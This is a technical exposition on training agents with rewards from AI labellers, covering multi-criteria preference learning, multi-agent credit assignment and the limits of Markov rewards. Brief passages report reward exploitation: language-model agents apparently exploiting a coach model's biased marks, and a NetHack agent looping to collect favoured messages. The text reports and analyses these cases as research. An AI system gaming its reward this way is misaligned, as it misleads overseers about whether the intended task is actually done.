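These methods require a record of which labels came from the same person. An even split between two answers may mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the people strongly prefer each. One anonymous comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough under certain assumptions. Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is.

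An AI labeller could supply unlimited labels for every group, but the results of Occhipinti and colleagues are a reason not to rely on a profile in the prompt to produce them. A developer who wants a reward for a particular group needs labels from its members, at least to check the AI's labels.

### Blackwell winners

Separate labels remove cycles caused by mixing criteria, but a labeller may still be inconsistent within one criterion. Zhang and colleagues checked this with Qwen3-14B as the labeller on 100 prompts, each with its own checklist. Judging each item separately produced fewer cycles than judging the whole checklist at once, but didn't eliminate them.

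Nash learning handles cyclic preferences on one criterion by training a policy to do well against the opponent most likely to beat it. To extend it to several criteria, Zhang and colleagues start from the Blackwell winner, which Bhatia and colleagues proposed in 2020. The Blackwell winner is the policy with the best guaranteed win rate when an adversary chooses both the opponent and the criterion.

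Suppose answer X always beats Y on helpfulness, and Y always beats X on harmlessness. A policy that always gives X never wins if the opponent gives Y and the criterion is harmlessness. A policy that gives each answer half the time wins at least 25% of the time, which is the best guarantee with only these two answers. Now suppose a compromise answer, Z, beats X 40% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and beats Y 90% of the time on helpfulness and 40% on harmlessness. Always giving Z wins at least 40% of the time. No other policy guarantees as much, so Z is the Blackwell winner.

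The order of play matters in this game. If the adversary had to choose first, the policy could copy the opponent and win 50% of the time on every criterion. With a single criterion, moving second brings no such advantage. Self-play relies on this, so it doesn't carry over directly to several criteria.

Training a separate adversary would be expensive, and a very strong one could make every policy look bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the opponent for drifting from a reference policy. They call the solution the maximum-entropy Blackwell winner:

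$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{k}\,\min_{\pi'}\,\big(P^k(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big].$$

Here $P^k$ is the policy's win rate on criterion $k$, and $\beta$ is the price the opponent pays for drifting.

The penalty gives the opponent's best reply a simple formula. The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by $e^{-w/\beta}$, where $w$ is the trained policy's win rate against that answer, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier for an answer that the policy beats only 30% of the time is about 55 times as large as for one that it beats 70% of the time. The opponent needs no training, and the worst criterion can be found by checking each one on the list.

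The resulting algorithm, PROSPER, repeats these steps:

1. For each prompt, sample answers from the current policy and the reference policy.
2. Have the labeller compare them on every checklist item.
3. Find the item on which the policy does worst, giving more weight to reference answers that are hard to beat.
4. Calculate how well each sampled answer does on that item against the same weighted answers.
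5. Adjust the policy so that answers with higher win rates become more likely, by an amount that depends on the difference.

Zhang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On 500 new prompts, their training labeller preferred the larger model's answers to those of its starting model about three quarters of the time. GPT-5 mini judged the following benchmarks, for the model with 7 billion parameters:

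| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Checklist marks with fixed weights | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one label for the whole checklist | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, reference policy as the fixed opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER did much better than a method with fixed weights, but that method also marked answers one at a time, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference. Comparing PROSPER with the version that uses one label for the whole checklist is a fairer test of separate criteria. Using separate labels raised the score by 5 points on Arena-Hard but barely changed it on AlpacaEval, and the average on five tests of other abilities fell from 72.6 to 71.7. The results don't show whether people would notice an improvement.

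### Someone still has to choose the weights

Each of these remedies still involves a decision about what matters most. For each prompt, PROSPER puts all the weight on the criterion where the policy does worst, rather than using fixed weights. In the headache rubric described earlier, symptoms that need urgent care were worth three times as much as avoiding jargon. If the policy did worst on jargon, PROSPER would train on jargon alone for that prompt. Whoever writes the checklist also decides which qualities can count.

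Treating people equally still leaves a choice of how to combine their benefits, and we can't determine mathematically which way is fair. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The average benefit is the same, but multiplying the benefits instead of adding them favours the first answer, because $2 \times 2$ is more than $3 \times 1$.

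A label that pools several criteria or several people's judgments also weights them, in a way that is hard to see or change. The weighting depends on how many labels each person or criterion contributes and on which answers are in the data. Constitutional AI's reward model learned from more comparisons for harmlessness than for helpfulness, so the balance between the two depended partly on the size of each set.

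If each criterion is scored separately, a developer can change the weights without collecting new labels. An answer that is best on every criterion comes first under any positive weights, so the choice of weights matters only where criteria conflict. The developer could apply several reasonable weightings to the same scores, find the prompts where the top answer changes, and have people review those cases.

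## One ranking for several agents

Suppose two robots, green and orange, have to press two switches to open a door. Green takes a step towards the left switch, and orange takes a step away from the right one. An AI labeller that has to say whether the team is better off has no good answer, because the two steps cancel out. If its answers split evenly, the old and new states get the same score, so a reward based on the change in score is zero for both robots. If the labeller judges each robot separately, it might answer 80% of the time that green's step helped and 80% of the time that orange's step did harm. The Bradley-Terry model turns those shares into a reward of 1.39 for green and −1.39 for orange.

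Credit assignment in a team means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. This problem is distinct from preference cycles, because even a perfect ranking of the team's states, for instance by how many steps the team still needs, may not show who brought the team closer to the goal. If the green agent presses its switch while the orange agent wanders off, the new state is clearly better, and a shared reward encourages orange to wander off again.

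A shared reward can still be right on average. Suppose each agent's step raises or lowers the team's score by 1, and the teammates' steps are random. An agent then earns an average of 1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one, plus noise from its teammates' steps. The variance of that noise equals the number of teammates, so an agent with nine teammates needs about nine times as much experience as an agent with one to tell good steps from bad ones as reliably. In this simple case, using one ranking for the whole team slows learning but doesn't bias it.

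### Labels from each agent's point of view

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, extended the score-change method of *Navigating Noisy Feedback* to teams. Their method, LLM-guided Credit Assignment, has five steps:

1. Infer the goal. The software records one attempt that runs until the team succeeds. The team's own reward is zero at most steps, so the few states with a positive reward are milestones and those with a negative reward are states to avoid. Descriptions of these states, in order, go into the prompt.
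2. Describe each state once per agent. The description calls the agent under judgement "ego" and the others "teammate".
3. Ask about that agent's action. The prompt tells the labeller to assume that the teammate will do what is best for the team, then asks whether the ego agent's action helps. "Yes" means that the later state is better for this agent, and "no" means that the earlier one is. The same step can therefore carry opposite labels for two agents.
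4. Fit a score function for each role. Agents with the same role share one, because each sees the state described from its own position.
5. Reward each agent with the change in its own score, or with 0 if it stayed still.

The assumption about teammates is meant to prevent indecision. An agent that watches where its teammate is heading and picks the other switch will keep changing its choice if the teammate does the same. An agent may also learn to do all the work itself because its teammate is idle.

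### The three tasks

| Task | Agents | Goal | Labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two switches | Two, same role | Press both switches, then reach a target behind the door | 4,400 |
| Victims and rubble | Two, different roles | One heals victims, the other clears rubble | 2,000 per role |
| Pistons | Five, same role | Move up and down to push a ball to the left | 1,000 |

In the rubble task, two pieces of rubble block the way to one victim, a third piece blocks nothing, and another victim is easy to reach. The team finishes fastest if one agent starts with the blocking rubble while the other heals the victim it can reach. Much of this plan was already in the prompt, which included which rubble blocked which passage and that the healer should begin with victims it could reach. Some of the coordination therefore came from the person who wrote the prompt.

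Lin and colleagues compared their method with four others. Two used MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training teams. One of these used only the team reward, and the other added simple hand-written rewards for each agent, except in the piston task, which had none. The other two methods, VDN and QMIX, learn a separate value for each agent's actions and combine these values into an estimate of the team's return.

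With GPT-4o as the labeller, the team of agents in the two-switch task reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps and learned faster than with any comparison method. Labels from a compressed Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters led to slower learning, though asking the model about each pair twice fixed this. Labels from the version with 8 billion parameters didn't produce a useful policy. In the rubble task, all three labellers led to the best return. GPT-4o's labels worked slightly better than a hand-written rule, which always sent the clearing agent to the blocking rubble first, even when the agent was passing other rubble it would have to come back for.

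On the piston task, agents trained with labels from either Llama model learned the best policy within 18,000 steps, while the comparison methods failed. GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics, and its labels led to slower learning. A generally stronger model isn't always the better labeller, but each condition had only three training runs, so small differences mean little.

The short training runs also favoured the AI labels, because QMIX and VDN began to learn much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, by which point the experiments with AI labels had ended.

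### Whether one label per team is enough

None of the four comparison methods used AI labels for the team as a whole. The experiments therefore show that frequent rewards from an AI labeller work better than rare rewards from the environment, but not that separate labels for each agent work better than a shared label. To test this directly, the same labeller could judge the same pairs once for the team and once for each agent.

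Others have used one label per team. In *MisoDICE* (2025), GPT-4o compares whole battles from a combat game, using details such as each unit's health, position and losses. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on comparisons of their joint results. Fixed scoring rules supplied the labels, so labelling mistakes didn't affect the results. The table shows the results for models that couldn't see each other's work.

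| Task | No training | One label per team | Scoring rule as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, quality score | 22.9 | 86.3 | 93.5 |
| Programs that pass the tests | 50.0% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Correct function calls | 12.8% | 22.7% | 43.8% |
| Travel plans without basic errors | 66.2% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

One label was enough for both agents to improve on every task. The gap between the last two columns comes from replacing exact scores with comparisons and a reward model. Credit assignment doesn't explain it, because the scoring rule also gave both agents the same reward. A version of DPO for teams did better on summaries (92.9) but reduced the share of sound travel plans to 41.5%, well below the untrained pair. With only two agents, though, a shared label adds little noise.

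### When teammates don't act well

Whether an action helps often depends on what the teammates do next. Suppose two robots can lift a beam together or each clear a small pile of rubble alone. The table shows the benefit to the team:

| | Orange lifts | Orange clears |
|---|---|---|
| Green lifts | 10 | 2 |
| Green clears | 2 | 4 |

A labeller that assumes an ideal teammate will always prefer that green lift. Early in training, orange may lift only 10% of the time. The expected benefit to the team is then $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$ if green lifts and $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.8$ if it clears, so the label is wrong for the team as it currently behaves. It can still be the more useful label, because orange's labels also favour lifting, and training moves both robots towards the benefit of 10. The assumption helps as long as every agent learns from such labels, but it is a bad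 one if orange is broken or is a person with other plans.

A single ranking also doesn't settle which of several good plans to follow. If two robots stand midway between two switches and both head left, each can count as acting well on the assumption that the other will go right.

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, take the opposite approach and judge each agent with its teammates' actual policies held fixed. In their basic algorithm, an agent adopts a new policy whenever its own labeller prefers the result. They prove that this ends in a Nash equilibrium. Every accepted change raises the team's return and there are finitely many policies, so the changes must stop, and they can stop only when no agent can raise the return by changing its policy alone.

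An equilibrium may still be a poor result. If both robots clear rubble, the team gets 4, and if only one of them switches to lifting, the team gets 2. Labels based on actual teammates would therefore keep both robots clearing rubble, while labels that assume ideal teammates could lead them to a better result.

The proof also assumes that each agent's labeller prefers a change exactly when it raises the expected return of the whole team, which is much of what credit assignment is supposed to provide. Mu and colleagues argue that judging one agent is easier than judging a team. This is plausible for the agent's visible behaviour, but a labeller shown only the goalkeeper may not account for how the goalkeeper's choices harm the attack. In practice, they fit a reward model for each agent and train the team on the sum of the rewards. This further assumes that the harm to other agents never outweighs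 one agent's gain.

### Why the shaping guarantee doesn't apply

Potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a team's task unchanged. The rewards in LLM-guided Credit Assignment don't qualify as potential-based shaping because, as in the single-agent version, they replace the task's reward and leave out the discount. They also give an agent 0 when it doesn't move, which causes an additional problem.

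Suppose green's score is 1 when the robots stand at different switches and 0 when they stand at the same one. Both robots start at the left switch.

| Step | Green's reward with the rule | Green's reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| Green moves right | 1 | 1 |
| Orange follows | 0 | −1 |
| Green moves left | 1 | 1 |
| Orange follows | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 |

With the rule, green has earned 2 even though the robots end where they began. Without the rule, green's total is zero, but only because green is penalized for orange's mistakes. Orange loses 1 each time it follows, so a well-trained orange would stop following. The loop is therefore mainly a danger while a teammate still acts badly.

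This happens because each agent's score depends on where its teammates are, so a teammate's move can change it. This may explain why, in one episode that Lin and colleagues plotted from the rubble task, the healing agent received a penalty at two steps when its teammate made significant progress and it did nothing special itself. They suggest that the labeller was discouraging the agent from being lazy. But separate labels should prevent misplaced credit such as a penalty for a teammate's success, and the healer sometimes has to wait in this task.

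### Ranking the agents against each other

A labeller can also compare two agents at the same moment and say which contributes more. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *MARS-RA* with teams of two to four simulated robots. They showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the camera images of two robots, in both orders, and let it declare a tie. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers to get a contribution score for each robot, then converted the scores into shares that add up to 1 and used each robot's share as its potential. Unlike LLM-guided Credit Assignment, this method adds its shaping reward to the task's own reward in the form that the guarantee requires.

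The trained teams got through a doorway without colliding in 52% of attempts, herded sheep into another room in 68% and collected all the balls in a room in 46%. The other methods tested all stayed below 50% on every task. When Gemini instead gave each robot a score between 0 and 1, with the same kind of shaping, training was less stable and results were worse overall. But on five tasks from the cooking game Overcooked, direct scores did about as well as comparisons.

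The comparisons were right just over 70% of the time, judged against a detailed reward that the robots never saw. Most mistakes came when every robot was facing a wall. Wang and colleagues also report that 8.95% of triples were cyclic, against 25% for random choices. The 25% rate applies to a labeller that can't declare ties. If ties, wins and losses are equally likely, 7.4% of triples would be cyclic by chance, so the reported rate isn't clearly low.

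Shares also have a drawback when agents improve together. Two robots with contribution scores of 1 and 0 have shares of 73% and 27%. If both then contribute much more but the gap between their scores stays the same, their shares don't change, so the improvement can affect only the task's reward, not the shaping reward. Mu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that comparing agents makes sense only if they do similar work. There may be no useful answer to whether a goalkeeper or a striker contributed more.

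### What would have happened otherwise

Older methods define credit without a labeller, by asking how the result would have changed had one agent acted differently. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, trace the idea to the difference rewards of David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, which replace one agent's action with a fixed default:

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

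Here $G$ is the team's reward, $a_i$ the agent's action, $a_{-i}$ its teammates' actions and $c_i$ the default. In the opening example, green's step adds 1 and orange's subtracts 1, so the team's total is 0. If green had stood still, the total would have been −1, so green's credit is 1. If orange had stood still, the total would have been 1, so orange's credit is −1. COMA, a method from 2018, uses a learned estimate of the team's return to compare the action with the average of the agent's other options instead of a default.

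These definitions also fail when either of two agents could have opened the door alone and both pushed it. Removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every possible group of teammates, which gives each agent half the credit, but the number of groups to average over doubles with each extra agent.

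Rare rewards are a bigger practical problem. If the team fails whatever green does, the difference is zero and green learns nothing, while an AI labeller can still identify that green moved the right way. COMA learned no meaningful cooperation in Wang and colleagues' experiments. But a researcher with a simulator can check counterfactual credit by running the alternative, while an AI label only estimates what would have happened.

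### Teams of language models

In teams of language-model agents, one agent might plan, another write code and a third check the answer. Most of the methods published for these teams in 2026 don't use AI rankings. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers up to July 2026, counts four methods designed mainly for assigning credit within such teams. Only one of the four relies on an AI evaluator, which gives marks rather than rankings.

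That method comes from *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026). A "coach" model marks every action from 0 to 10 after seeing the agent's role, its input and any error messages. If an agent can't find a file that an earlier agent should have saved, the earlier agent gets the low mark. On 30 competition problems, a team built from a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 49.2% to 66.7%. The higher score comes from the best of several checkpoints tested on the same problems, so it probably overstates the gain.

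On data analysis, the same method at first improved performance on both kinds of task, predicting categories and predicting numbers. Later, success at predicting categories fell back to its starting level. The coach had given higher marks on number tasks throughout, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agents exploited this. The training algorithm compared each mark with the average for a mixed batch of tasks, so even mediocre work on a number task could get an above-average mark. Comparing two attempts at the same task would have cancelled out that bias.

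Other methods measure one agent's effect directly. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) blanks out one worker's contribution and checks whether the team's answer is still correct. This method averaged 32.6 on four research benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best method that gave every agent the same reward. In *COSAC* (2026), four small models answered science questions in turn, and giving each model separate credit helped most clearly when the reward depended on the models agreeing.

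Removing an agent also changes what the later agents read, so Chen and colleagues instead replace a single message and let the rest of the team finish from there. If the agents read only recorded text, the software can restart exactly from any message. With four runs per alternative message, the resulting ranking of messages had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 runs. A network trained to predict the outcomes reached only 0.29.

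They also trained two-agent teams in mathematics, with five runs per method. Teams trained with separate credit for each message solved 82.8% of 500 problems, compared with 74.5% for teams in which every message in a run got the same score. This is more direct evidence for separate credit than the experiments with AI labels provide, although the advantage seemed smaller when the agents could write longer answers. The method has limits in long chains, where an early message may have little effect on the result. With ten agents, this was true of the first agent's messages, and rankings of them from two halves of the data were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01).

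Zhang treats an AI judgement of credit as a stand-in until someone has checked it against such re-runs. For a team that communicates in text, a developer could replace one message at each of a few hundred points, let the team finish several times, and count how often the labeller prefers the message that led to better results. Physical robots can't return to an earlier moment as easily, so AI labels are more useful for them but also harder to check.

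## States whose value depends on what came before

Opening a door in NetHack is usually progress, because there may be something useful behind it, but opening the same door for the tenth time is pointless. A reward model that scores only the current message gives both the same score, because the screen shows "The door opens." each time.

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The assumption can fail even if the labeller makes no mistakes and its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose an agent has to visit a triangle and then a circle. Before it has visited the triangle, standing at the triangle is better than standing at the circle. Afterwards, standing at the circle is better. If a labeller who knows the history compares the two positions equally often before and after the triangle visit,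 its labels are all correct but split evenly, so the fitted scores are equal.

### How Motif discouraged repetition

Klissarov and colleagues adjusted the score of each NetHack message before using it as a reward. If $r(m)$ is the score of message $m$, and $N(m)$ is the number of times it has appeared in the episode so far, including the current time, the reward is

$$R(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)/N(m)^3 & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

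Suppose "The door opens." has a score of 1. The agent earns 1 the first time this message appears, $1/8 = 0.125$ the second time and $1/27 \approx 0.037$ the third time, for a total of 1.16 instead of 3. It earns 0.001 the tenth time, and the total stays below 1.21 however often the message repeats. After the first appearance, almost any new message that scores above the threshold is worth more than a repeat.

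The threshold $\epsilon$ was the median score, so about half of the rewards became zero. It was meant to remove noise from doubtful labels, not to deal with history. It also removed the penalties, so the agent received zero reward instead of a negative one for messages about kicking the kitten, which had some of the lowest scores.

To test both steps, Klissarov and colleagues varied the exponent and the threshold on the task of maximising the game score. Most values worked about equally well, but an exponent of zero, which removes the count, did worse. The labeller favoured messages about armour and weapons, but the agent had no action for using them in this version of the game, so without the count it kept seeking them in endless loops. Even with the count, the agent did much worse when every message had the same score of 1 than when the scores came from AI labels.

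The count is a crude fix because it applies to messages rather than to individual doors. If the agent opens ten different doors, it still gets only a thousandth as much reward for the tenth as for the first.

### Tasks that no history-free reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can express at all. They considered three ways of specifying a task:

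- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make all of them equally good and every other policy worse. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ as long as each beats all the others.
- A partial order of policies, which might rank some as excellent and some as terrible and leave the rest unranked.
- A partial order of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This can express a preference about how the agent reaches a goal as well as whether it does.

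"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Moving left from a given square is correct for an agent that has been moving left and wrong for one that has been moving up, but the reward has to be the same for both because it can't depend on earlier moves.

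A second example has the structure of the following task. A robot patrols two rooms in turn, and in each room it has time to check either the door or the window. Its owner wants one door and one window checked per round and doesn't mind which is which. Let $d_1$ and $w_1$ be the rewards for checking the door and the window in the first room, and $d_2$ and $w_2$ the rewards in the second. Then

$$(d_1 + w_2) + (w_1 + d_2) = (d_1 + d_2) + (w_1 + w_2).$$

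The left side adds up the rewards for the two acceptable rounds, and the right side adds up the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. Since the sums are equal, the acceptable rounds can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies the rewards in the second room by a constant. Score changes don't help either. They stop an agent from profiting from a loop, but every round of this patrol is a loop, so without discounting every round would earn zero.

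*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the patrol, one reward could count doors and another could count windows, with at least one of each required per round.

### Deciding whether a suitable reward exists

For a small environment whose rules are known, Abel and colleagues give a method that either finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

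1. List the acceptable policies and every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single action.
2. For each policy, calculate how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Its total reward is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
3. Require the acceptable policies to have equal totals, and the others to have totals lower by at least a margin $\epsilon$.
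4. Use linear programming, a standard way of optimising under such constraints, to find the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible.

If the largest margin is positive, the rewards express the task; otherwise no Markov reward does. In the patrol example, let each acceptable round have a total reward of $V$. The totals for the other two rounds then add up to $2V$, but the constraints require them to add up to at most $2V - 2\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ can't be positive.

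The method runs in polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Abel and colleagues applied it to random sets of policies in environments with a handful of states, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets were inexpressible. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to contrived examples, though random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people want done. The method needs a full description of the environment, so it can't be used for a game like NetHack or a real kitchen.

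### What counts as the state

These results take the set of states as given and assume a finite environment, deterministic policies, and a reward and policy that each depend only on the current state. They ignore how the agent learns. If the patrol robot's state included what it checked in the previous room, a reward of 1 for checking the other thing in the second room would express the task exactly. On the grid, adding the agent's last move to its position would be enough. The theorem therefore shows only that a particular description of the state can leave out too much for a reward to express such goals.

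Not every example from Abel and colleagues depends on history. In one, the one acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable policy only in what it does in a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses this case using a theory where preferences are about outcomes. Since the two policies always lead to the same outcomes, it's hard to see what preferring one to the other would mean.

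The usual definition of a chatbot's state includes the question and all the text written so far, so the reward for an answer can depend on all of it. The problem mainly affects agents whose reward model sees only a single image or a short message.

### Showing the labeller more of the history

An AI labeller can judge the order of events if it compares segments or whole attempts instead of single states, but the reward model must also be able to use that information. The usual method, which goes back to Christiano and colleagues, scores a segment by adding up the scores of its steps. No such sum could reproduce the correct ranking of patrols, even if the labeller ranked every patrol correctly.

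Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a reward model that takes in video instead. It scores each moment from eight frames sampled from the attempt so far, including the first and the current one, and it also learns to say which of two videos shows the task done better. The training needed no AI labeller because the correct choice followed from how the pair was made:

- A successful attempt beats a failed one.
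- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different task.
- A video played forwards beats one that is partly or wholly rewound, which imitates an agent undoing its own progress.

All videos had the same number of frames, so the model couldn't use length as a sign of quality. It distinguished successful from poorer attempts 32% better, in relative terms, than the best earlier models. The drawback is the amount of data used, more than a million attempts by 21 kinds of robot and by people. The model also doesn't necessarily learn to use history in its scores, because when a rewound video returns to an earlier frame, the target score returns to that frame's earlier value.

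Giving an off-the-shelf labeller more history makes each query longer. Luu and colleagues showed Gemini three frames of each attempt, and it labelled 69% to 81% of pairs correctly, depending on the task. Policies trained on Gemini's labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 78% for policies trained in the same way on correct labels. Luu and colleagues didn't isolate how much the extra frames improved accuracy.

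*VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) shows movement without adding images to the query. It draws the path of the robot's gripper on the final image of each attempt, in a colour that darkens over time. This improved GPT-4o's label accuracy by about 15–20% on Meta-World tasks. The method requires the gripper's coordinates and the camera's exact position, and a path doesn't show whether the robot pressed a button on the way. The trained policies also did better, but Singh and colleagues changed how the reward model was trained as well, so the drawings may not account for all of that improvement.

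Text descriptions may convey some histories better than images do. *PRIMT* (2025) reports that vision-language models labelled attempts more accurately when the attempts looked more different. It hypothesizes that language models reading a text description do better when the attempts differ in how they unfold over time.

### Comparing attempts within a stage

Longer segments can raise a different problem. To open a window, a robot has to grasp the handle and then pull it. If one segment shows grasping and the other pulling, a labeller may choose the one showing the later step, as people tended to do in an experiment reported in *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025). The label then gives no information about how to grasp or pull well.

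Suppose a task has ten stages, all equally common in the data. Only about one random pair in ten compares two segments from the same stage. If the segment from the later stage always wins the other comparisons, learning how to act within each stage takes about ten times as many labels as it would if both segments in each pair came from the same stage. In the worst case that Luan and colleagues analyse, the number of labels needed grows with the square of the number of stages for random pairs, but only linearly for same-stage pairs.

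The method doesn't need a list of stages. It learns how long the current policy takes to get from one state to another, and treats two segments as belonging to the same stage if their starts and ends are all close together by this measure. It then chooses close pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. The table compares its success at opening a door with that of PEBBLE, an established method that considers only disagreement.

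| Labels | Pairs from similar stages | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

A program that knew the true reward supplied these labels, so the experiment shows that fewer labels are needed but not how the method affects an AI labeller's accuracy. Accuracy could fall, since two attempts at grasping a handle look much more alike than grasping and pulling. Katkuri and colleagues got their best results by instead showing a vision-language model images from different stages. Close comparisons are probably more informative if the labeller is accurate, but a weak labeller may only be able to judge distant ones.

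Comparisons within stages also don't show how the stages rank against each other. The scores would fit those labels just as well if 5 were added to every score in the grasping stage, but an agent rewarded with the scores themselves might then keep grasping and never pull. The analysis by Luan and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that each stage leads to the next whatever the agent does. In practice, their method favours pairs from the same stage but doesn't require them, so some comparisons are still between different stages.

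*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate score for each stage of a task and keeps track of which stage the robot is in. The score is the similarity between the camera image and a description of the current subtask, so it requires no preference labels. When the image is similar enough to a picture of the subtask's goal, the software moves on to the next description. The main added requirement is one goal picture per stage, which an image generator can supply. On these tasks, robots trained without the stages learned more slowly but eventually succeeded as often, which may be because the method also kept the task's own reward for success.

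### Adding memory to the state

A stage number is a simple kind of memory. A reward machine generalises it with a small diagram of situations and the events that lead from one to another. For the triangle and the circle, the machine starts in "nothing visited", moves to "triangle visited" when the agent reaches the triangle, and gives a reward when the agent then reaches the circle. The agent's state becomes the camera image plus the machine's current position in the diagram, which makes the reward Markov again. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express an ordering of policies that no Markov reward on the original states can.

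*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write the machine from a description of the task, and a vision-language model to identify which events had occurred in recorded images. The paper also tested how memory affects the vision-language model's judgement, using 200 perfect attempts at visiting a triangle and then a circle. The model saw the images in random order and estimated the progress shown in each. A correlation of 1 means the estimates put the images in exactly the right order.

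| What the model judged | Correlation with the true order |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.54 |
| Images with visited objects coloured yellow | 0.88 |
| Each half of the task separately | 0.99 |

The model was the same in all three cases, so most of its apparent errors came from missing history. It was estimating progress rather than labelling preferences, but a labeller comparing two of the ordinary images would also lack that history.

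The trained agents benefited too. They visited three coloured triangles in the right order in every test, compared with 31% of tests when the reward was the same model's estimate of progress on the whole task. When the task was to pick up a ball, a box and another ball, the success rates were 93% and 38%. The comparison agents had their own memory in both environments, so giving memory only to the policy was not enough.

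Labelling takes one query per event type for each recorded attempt, so 1,000 attempts and six event types require 6,000 queries. The same answers can be used for any number of tasks in that environment. Parac and colleagues also needed some correctly labelled attempts to measure how often the model was wrong. Experts wrote the machines for the experiments with trained agents, but in a separate test the language model wrote an equivalent machine in 114 of 120 tries.

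Memory makes some labelling mistakes more harmful. If the model wrongly labels an image as showing the agent at the triangle, the machine moves on and scores the rest of the attempt by the wrong standard. With a false alarm in 2% of images, the chance of at least one in 50 images is 64%. Parac and colleagues therefore give each place in the diagram a probability instead of settling on one. When they reversed 2% of the event labels in a grid world, agents trained this way succeeded 79% of the time on one task, compared with 55% when every label was treated as correct. But on a task that involved closing a drawer and a window, which the model was bad at recognising, agents succeeded only 53% of the time, compared with 97% with correct labels.

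A reward machine solves the door problem with two situations, "not yet opened" and "opened". But if the agent can open ten doors in any order, the machine needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ situations, and no finite machine can keep an unlimited count. The count that Klissarov and colleagues used works for any number of repetitions and doesn't require a list of the doors in advance, but it can't express that the triangle has to come before the circle.
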